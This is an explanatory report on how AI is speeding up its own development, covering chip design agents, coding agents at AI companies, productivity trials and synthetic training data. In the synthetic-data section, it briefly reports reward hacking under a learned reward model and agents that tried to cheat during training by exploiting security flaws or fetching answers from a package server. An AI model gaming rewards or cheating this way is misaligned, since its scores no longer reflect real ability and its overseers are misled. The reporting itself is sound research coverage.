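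The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks, or 21%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. The agents' tests often missed bugs even when they exercised most of a design, and many failures began with an incomplete list of features. An agent writing tests has to work out what could go wrong, without the ready-made tests that let an agent writing a circuit retry until it passes. AI is therefore weakest at verification, which is already the most expensive part of chip design.

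### Chips that agents have designed

Agents can take a small chip design from written requirements to layout. Krishna and colleagues gave Verkor's agent a 219-word list of requirements and a simulator for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. The agent wrote the RTL, compared its behaviour with the simulator's, traced the errors and revised the design when signals arrived late. After twelve hours, it had produced the layout of a processor that ran at 1.48 gigahertz, below the 1.6 gigahertz target, and performed roughly like an Intel chip from 2011.

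The agent could check its design against the simulator, but a team designing a new kind of chip wouldn't have a ready-made reference like that. The layout also used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so no factory could manufacture it as it stood. The agent made some elementary mistakes, such as assuming that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a faster circuit. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still need to guide it. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an AI accelerator that a newer version of the agent had built in 80 hours.

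Another start-up, Architect Labs, went from specification to a working prototype of its Redwood accelerator in under two weeks. Two people wrote the specification, and AI generated and verified the logic. But Tom's Hardware notes that Redwood runs on a reprogrammable chip, and its advertised advantage over an Nvidia product is a projection for a version that nobody has manufactured.

Jalapeño is better evidence because the chip has been built. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from the company's models. Shan and colleagues' figure of 16 months includes earlier hiring and planning. Nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI, and Broadcom contributed long experience of turning designs into silicon. AI's effect on the circuits is easier to see. AI-assisted work reduced the area of the chip's matrix units by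 10% and its vector units by 8%. These savings are useful but small compared with the 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt that OpenAI measured against Nvidia systems. Most of that advantage must have come from other sources, such as the architecture and newer memory. Google made a similar kind of gain by using its AlphaEvolve agent to simplify a circuit in one of its chips.

Investors expect much more. Ricursive, founded by Goldie and Mirhoseini, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation within four months of starting (Elektroniktidningen, *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*). ChipAgents, which builds agents for design and verification, has raised about $134 million in total (Stanciuc, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*, 2026). Other start-ups sell AI developers training environments for hardware engineering. Data is a large part of what they offer, because most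 real designs stay inside chip companies (Huxiu, *RSI 的新闭环*, 2026).

### Inside the factory

Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and process engineers have to find the right settings for each one, such as gas flow, pressure and temperature. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) compared engineers with algorithms on a simulated etching step, where each tried to reach a target at the lowest cost in experiments. Experienced engineers made faster progress at first, but algorithms were cheaper close to the target. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish cut the cost by half compared with the expert alone. The result comes from a simulation, but it suggests that AI can reduce the number of test wafers a factory needs.

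AI also contributes to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. The features are so small that light spreads out as it passes the mask, so engineers calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print the right shape. TSMC has adopted Nvidia's cuLitho software, which moves this calculation from ordinary processors to graphics chips. Nvidia reported in 2024 that 350 of its H100 systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones, and that an AI model that proposes a nearly finished mask then doubled the speed. Most of the gain therefore came from faster hardware. The software shortens mask preparation, but wafers still take as long to go through the factory.

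*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives several reasons to expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Chip specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves less text for AI to learn from, and they work outside AI companies. Many experiments also need physical equipment, which makes feedback slow and expensive.

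Forethought expects full automation of chip production to come last, because it requires advanced robotics across the whole supply chain. Robots would have to mine and transport materials, build the factories and run the machines. Chip production could then grow without more human workers, as 80,000 Hours argues about the wider economy.

### What happens when design time halves

Jalapeño's schedule shows how much it would help if AI sped up design by halving the time from the start of work to tape-out, assuming everything after tape-out takes as long as OpenAI and Shan et al. expect.

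| | Start to tape-out | Start to first deployment | Start to most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's schedule | 16 months | 29 months | 40 months |
| Design time halved | 8 months | 21 months | 32 months |
| Design takes no time | 0 months | 13 months | 24 months |

Halving design time would bring most of the chips into use 1.25 times as fast. Even instant design would make the process only about 1.7 times as fast, because 24 of the 40 months come after tape-out. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams using agents will reach tape-out on the most complex designs in three to six months. On Jalapeño's schedule, those chips would still take two more years to arrive in large numbers.

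Mistakes can use up the time that faster design saves. Unlike a software bug, which a company can correct with an update, a serious fault in a chip may require new masks and another manufacturing run. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars. If the second run took six months, as Jalapeño's first did, it would use up most of the eight months saved by halving the design time. Companies therefore have good reason to use time that AI saves in writing RTL for more verification.

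Faster design does more to increase how often new chips come out than to shorten the wait for each one. Companies already work on several generations at once; OpenAI was developing Jalapeño's successor, and planning the one after that, before it had deployed Jalapeño. A team that finishes designs twice as fast could start a new generation twice as often, provided it could also pay for the masks and secure factory space. Each chip would suit more recent AI models, since architects could make their decisions later. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* gives this as a main reason to automate design. Architects would still have to guess what models will need two years after tape-out.

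### Research effort and physical limits

Better chips also depend on better manufacturing technology, which has become much harder to improve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates the chip industry's research effort by dividing its research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year.

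An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which matches Forethought's estimate for computation per dollar. If AI doubled the industry's research effort, progress would at first be twice as fast, but the industry would also use up the easier ideas twice as fast. To maintain that pace, it would have to double its effort every five years instead of every ten.

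That requirement is modest if AI can supply the effort, since the capacity to run AI agents more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. But it will be hard to meet if progress depends mainly on test wafers, new machines and factory time, which more agents don't provide. Bloom and colleagues' measure combines all these kinds of spending, so it can't show how much progress extra thinking alone would produce.

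Physical limits are further off. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. At 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold improvement would take more than eleven years. If AI made chip technology advance twice as fast, it would take less than six.

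## AI writing and running the code that trains models

Engineers can change training code and start a run with it the same day, whereas a change to a chip takes years to reach a data centre. In the third feedback loop, coding agents write and run more of the software that produces AI models. Researchers can then test more ideas, lose less time to faults and get more useful work out of their existing chips. If the next model is a better programmer as a result, it can do more of the coding for the model after that.

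AI companies have published striking figures about this loop, but most are employees' own estimates or counts of code and hours of agent activity. The effect on finished research is much harder to measure, and independent studies have generally found smaller gains.

### What the agents do

Besides training code, agents write the evaluations that show whether a change helped, the scripts that prepare data, and the software that assigns jobs to chips. They also launch training runs, watch them for problems, and restart the ones that crash. At OpenAI, the agents' main work in January 2026 was research and infrastructure code, and by August they were also giving noticeably more technical help and monitoring more runs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provides some outside confirmation, having found that agents had done significant engineering work at AI companies.

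Repairs can be especially valuable because a small fault can stop a lot of work. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. According to Anthropic, this took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

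OpenAI's researchers also seem to need less help from one another. They post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

### From request to merged change

Suppose the chips in a two-month training run are idle 10% of the time, waiting for data. An engineer asks an agent to fix this without changing what the model learns.

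The agent reads the code and times each part of it. It finds that the program loads a new batch of text only after the chips have finished with the previous one, so it rewrites the program to load the next batch in advance. It runs the existing tests, then trains a small model once with the old code and once with the new. The prediction errors should match, but they don't, because the new code loads the batches in a different order. The agent corrects the order, and the errors then match.

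Next, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. A human engineer then reads the change and asks what happens if a chip fails while a batch is waiting. The agent adds a test for that case, the engineer approves the change, and the agent merges it.

If the fix removes all the waiting, the training run finishes six days sooner, which makes it about 1.11 times as fast.

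### How much code Claude writes at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the rest includes code that other software generated. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

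The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

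These two figures are hard to reconcile. If engineers each produced eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what each engineer produced in 2024. Engineers are probably not writing more code by hand than they did then; one Anthropic employee hadn't written any for about five months. Automatically generated code and gaps in the tracking may explain much of the difference, but if so, line counts are only a rough guide to how the work was split between engineers and Claude.

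Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors (failures in requests between programs) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is very unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't speed up the next model's development by four years.

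### The training-code speed test

Whenever Anthropic releases a Claude model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The faster version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code.

Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

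Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster as a result. The speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and code that engineers have already tuned for large runs has much less room for improvement. In the data-loading example, even a perfect fix could make the run only 1.11 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because each one started from the same code and had to pass the same checks. It shows that models have become much better at optimising code when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success.

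Much real work is less tidy than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents can only handle much shorter tasks in real research than their benchmark results suggest.

### Agent hours, spending and experiments at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the new figure is 24.8 hours of agent activity per eight human hours, added up across agents that work in parallel and the subagents they start. OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, so ten agents that each spend an hour on the same failed idea add ten hours to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details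 how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day.

Use is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June the top 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, so part of the gap may reflect different jobs.

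The number of experiments per active experimenter is more relevant to the next model. In August 2026 it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of coding agents. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over that period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even if they wrote all the code themselves. The count also doesn't measure how many experiments produced something useful.

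### METR's randomised trial

Measuring how much time AI saves requires knowing how long similar work takes without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used AI used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

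The developers had to define each task before they knew the result of the coin flip. They couldn't make AI look better by splitting a job into smaller pieces or writing more code for it. Becker and colleagues then estimated

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

with an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. A negative $S$ means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly +2% to +39%.

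A job that took an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it. The developers had expected the job to take about 46 minutes with AI, and after the study they still believed it had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast about 37 minutes.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent time prompting, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten conventions that the AI missed. The trial was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

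In an older and often-cited study, GitHub's researchers instead found that the company's Copilot assistant made developers 55% faster, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming. The 95 developers all built the same simple web server from scratch, and many similar programs were probably in the AI's training data. METR's developers worked on mature projects averaging more than a million lines of code, which is probably closer to conditions inside an AI company. But their tools date from early 2025, before the large rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's code, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The finding that experienced people can misjudge AI's effect by about 40 percentage points still matters for every survey since.

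### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

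METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which are the jobs where AI saves the most time. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

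Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took, because they did other work while they waited. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. These trials become less informative as AI becomes more useful, because they depend on people agreeing to work without it.

### What workers report

METR turned to a survey, which is cheaper and doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. The median answers were 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how the value question was worded.

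Speed can exceed value because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, when the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the apparent speedup for the week is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

The academic would seem to have done nearly four weeks' work in one, although the website may add very little to her research.

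METR recruited a non-random sample through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It paid about 70% of participants. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew that the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own gains.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR couldn't judge the remaining two.

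Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In an August 2025 survey, 132 of the company's engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to AI (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work like the academic's website. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

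By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's newest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR reviewed during an 11-week investigation at the company and considered very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and faster work by individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

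METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, a much smaller change than the polls suggest. Amdahl's law could reconcile the two: if about 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would be twice as fast. It is at least as likely that the employees overestimated the speedup.

Outsiders have little way to determine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it access and let it use their models for free. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research,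 as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey gave it little support. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

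### From lines of code to finished research

Code improves the next model only if it leads to a useful experiment, the experiment gives a reliable result, and the result still holds in the main training run. Productivity figures mostly measure the early steps.

The number of lines of code can increase simply because AI writes longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though they were slower overall. The number of pull requests can also increase when developers split one change into several. Running more experiments may produce more knowledge, but the count can also rise just because a lab has more chips and selects experiments less carefully.

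Companies also tend to publicise the projects that went well. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that this makes it hard to generalise from reports of AI's contributions to research. Someone who reads about Claude's two-hour repair of the crashing jobs, for example, doesn't learn how often similar attempts failed. METR adds that the size of AI's contributions relative to human effort is difficult to judge.

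METR suggests that companies ask managers, rather than individual engineers, how much more valuable their teams' work has become. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. That share would be a more direct measure than any count of code, but companies would have to decide how to credit an advance that a person proposed and an agent built and tested.

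### Review, unattended runs and the work left to people

Anthropic's automated reviewer only partly reduces the pressure on the people who check code. When the company tested it on past code changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

Mistakes in training code can be expensive because they don't always cause a crash. A program that accidentally repeats some of its data may run normally for weeks and produce a slightly worse model. Engineers who skim AI agents' code changes to keep up with them risk losing far more time than they save.

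Agents also still need help during long tasks. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. A person who steps in has to work out what the agent has done and where it went wrong, which is harder when several agents are running at once. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." If an agent fails unwatched overnight, the team may also lose that night's computing time.

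Much of the work left to people is choosing what to pursue. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to follow up. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Agents can build a prototype for each idea in an afternoon, but the company still has to decide which ones get scarce chips and a place in the next training run.

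## Training data generated by AI models

A model learns from its training data and from the scores it receives on practice problems, so even perfect training code can't teach it a skill that neither covers. The fourth feedback loop relies on synthetic data, training data that AI models generate, select or grade. A more capable model produces better examples, harder problems and more accurate grades for its successor to learn from.

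Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI is already making better training data for the next generation of models. Reports from Chinese developers support this view. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the makers of five leading open models all put synthetic data at the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. None released the data, so outsiders can't judge its quality.

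### Generate, check and train

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at competition mathematics. The model writes many solutions to each problem, including its reasoning. A verifier compares each solution's final answer with the known answer and discards the solutions that don't match. The developer then trains the next model on the remaining solutions. The new model solves more problems, including some that its predecessor almost never solved, so it can produce training data for harder ones.

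A model can improve by learning from its own output because a verifier adds new information by separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on the right ones teaches the model to do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset.

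However, the verifier's mistakes also get into the training data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to hard problems and 5% are right. The verifier accepts all 50 right answers, along with 2% of the 950 wrong ones, which is 19. Of the 69 answers it keeps, 28% are wrong. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, then

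$$\text{wrong share of what is kept} = \frac{a(1-p)}{p + a(1-p)}$$

On easier problems, where half of the answers are right, only 2% of the answers kept by the same verifier would be wrong. If just 1% of the answers were right, two-thirds of those it kept would be wrong. A verifier that seems reliable on easy problems can therefore fill the training set with wrong answers to the hardest ones, where the model has the most to learn.

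Verifiers also reject some right answers, for instance when the model writes 0.5 instead of ½. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved training by correcting for both kinds of error, which requires an estimate of how often each occurs.

### Stronger teachers and checkable rewards

Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The method is cheap and works well, but it mainly spreads abilities that the stronger model already has. A developer trying to build the world's best model has no stronger model to distill from.

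Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't need a teacher. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how far it could go in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared its mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran its code against tests. Each answer then received a score relative to the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

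where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. A negative score makes the model less likely to write similar answers. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps without giving it human examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

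R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and had the resulting model generate new answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes how DeepSeek then kept the best answers, added material on other subjects, and trained on the mixture of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models.

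DeepSeek used AI feedback for answers that have no known solution to compare with, such as advice or essays. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model, which scores new answers. DeepSeek used this kind of reward in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using it for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers.

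### Self-distillation

A single score does little to help a model find its mistake. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that uses the error messages many environments already return. SDPO has since become the standard of comparison in a test of how well AI agents can develop models on their own.

In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and then receives the comment "Don't include n." SDPO puts this comment into the model's prompt and has the same model recalculate how likely each token of its original answer was. The score for a token is

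$$A_t = \log \frac{\text{probability of the token with the feedback}}{\text{probability of the token without it}}$$

The probability falls sharply at the mistake and changes little elsewhere. Training then adjusts the model to make the better choice without seeing the feedback, using its own predictions with the feedback as the target.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of DeepSeek's method, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for the older method, and matched the older method's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. It did worse on undergraduate biology questions, scoring 56.8% against 59.9% after five hours of training. SDPO's advantage in programming grew with model size, probably because larger models make better use of feedback. If that continues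 at much larger sizes, better models will also be better at teaching themselves.

The methods differ in who writes the answers and how much the model learns from each one:

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A stronger model | The stronger model's answers |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A stronger model's probabilities for each token |
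| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | The model itself | One score per answer |
| Self-distillation | The model itself | Its own probabilities after reading feedback |

Developers often combine these training methods. DeepSeek trained its September 2026 model first on examples, then with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A student model can inherit its teacher's flaws along with its skills.

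### Self-play on problems a model sets itself

All these methods need a supply of problems, and in self-play the model writes those too. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes one model that alternates between proposing and solving tasks. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), it trains on three kinds of coding task. It has to predict a program's output from a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check that each task is valid and to find the right answer.

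The model earns a reward for proposing tasks that are hard but not impossible, so the tasks should get harder as it improves. It needs no human-written tasks, although the base model has already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

Progress from self-play levels off in practice, though in principle it could continue indefinitely. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposed problems stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. Standard measures of diversity don't detect this change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found that self-play depends on controlling what enters the training set and tying the reward to something real. If either fails, self-play normally collapses.

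*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) gives the model a third role, judging whether each proposed problem is natural and would help with problems it hasn't yet solved. The researchers tested this on theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each. But the small model had spent those rounds working towards these theorems, so the result doesn't show that it had become better at mathematics overall.

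In another approach, described in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the model writes optimisation problems and an established external solver calculates the correct answers. The model also receives a sample of earlier problems before writing new ones, which encourages variety.

### Agents that build training environments

To practise longer jobs, an agent needs an environment with files to edit, tools to use and tests to pass. *Agent World Model* (2026) argues that environments made by people lack variety and are hard to produce in large numbers. Its pipeline generated 1,000 environments, including simulated shops, banks and travel services.

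The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple way to make coding tasks. Software inserts a bug into a working program and writes a description of the problem. The developer knows a solution exists because the program worked before. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method in which agents break a working system so that other agents can learn to repair it.

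For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agents did most of this work:

1. One agent checks whether a software project can run by itself and whether a program could test the result. It then chooses a starting point and designs several difficult changes.
2. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
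4. An inspector reads their attempts and looks for unfair tests, factual errors and ways to cheat.
5. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again.

DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of errors. This is a direct form of recursive self-improvement, since the better tasks a model builds can improve the training of its successor. DeepSeek describes its model's ability to build tasks as "far from perfect".

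People still supply much of the starting material. DeepSeek's coding tasks come from public software projects and from sessions in which employees and partners used its models on real work. The company concentrates on tasks that are complex or that the model handled badly. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), which covers engineering work in the chip industry, the pipeline starts from scenarios that experts have reviewed.

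The environments also have to prevent agents from cheating during training. DeepSeek often saw agents try to cheat, for example by exploiting recently discovered security flaws or obtaining answers from a server that distributes software packages. An environment that is secure enough for one model may not be secure enough for the next, so developers have to keep improving their tests as their models improve.

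### Model collapse

If models learn mainly from the output of earlier models, small errors can accumulate over generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this model collapse. Models first lose information about rare cases in the original data, and later their output may look little like that data.

A bell curve shows why. Start with a curve whose variance, a measure of its width, is 1. Draw 100 random numbers from it and fit a new curve to them, using the average squared distance from their mean as the new variance. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the original curve, so the new variance is on average 1% too low. Now draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. After $k$ generations, the expected variance is

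$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^k$$

which is about 0.37 after 100 generations. The curve has lost most of its variance although nobody made a mistake.

Statisticians can correct the 1% bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) use the corrected formula in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, and the variance in every run still eventually shrinks towards zero. The expected variance stays at 1 only because a few runs become very wide for a time. The number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size.

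The results for words are similar. A word that appears once in a large text has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, while one that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations. Rare knowledge is therefore lost long before common knowledge.

Shumailov and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real language model. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. The models got worse at predicting real text and began to produce sentences the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the decline was only slight.

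Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. In one version, the stories each model generated replaced the previous dataset. In the other, the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Prediction error rose with every generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

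A simpler mathematical model helps explain the difference. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation $i$ adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, because each new generation's data makes up a smaller share of the total. The sum $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in the language experiment, so the benefit came from keeping the starting data, regardless of who or what wrote it.

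Filtering a model's output can make it more useful as training data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own images. Without a filter, the images deteriorated badly. When a verifier removed the poor ones, they became nearly as good as those from a generator trained on the full set of 60,000 digits. But the verifier contained information that the generator lacked. Their theory shows that the generator eventually converges on the assumptions built into the verifier, so unless the verifier is perfect, the gains stop and may even reverse.

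Running a program or measuring an experiment's outcome checks a model's output against information that did not come from a model. This is why reinforcement learning on code can continue for thousands of steps without the decline that Shumailov and colleagues observed in models trained on earlier models' output.

Researchers still disagree about how serious a threat model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is almost impossible. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. They concluded that the most alarming results come from experiments in which developers discard all their earlier data, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Since leading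 developers keep their old data and filter the new, a gradual loss of variety is a more realistic concern than sudden failure.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Better data also reduces the compute a developer needs, so most estimates count it as algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for this reason. The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), arguing that much of what people credit to algorithms comes from data.

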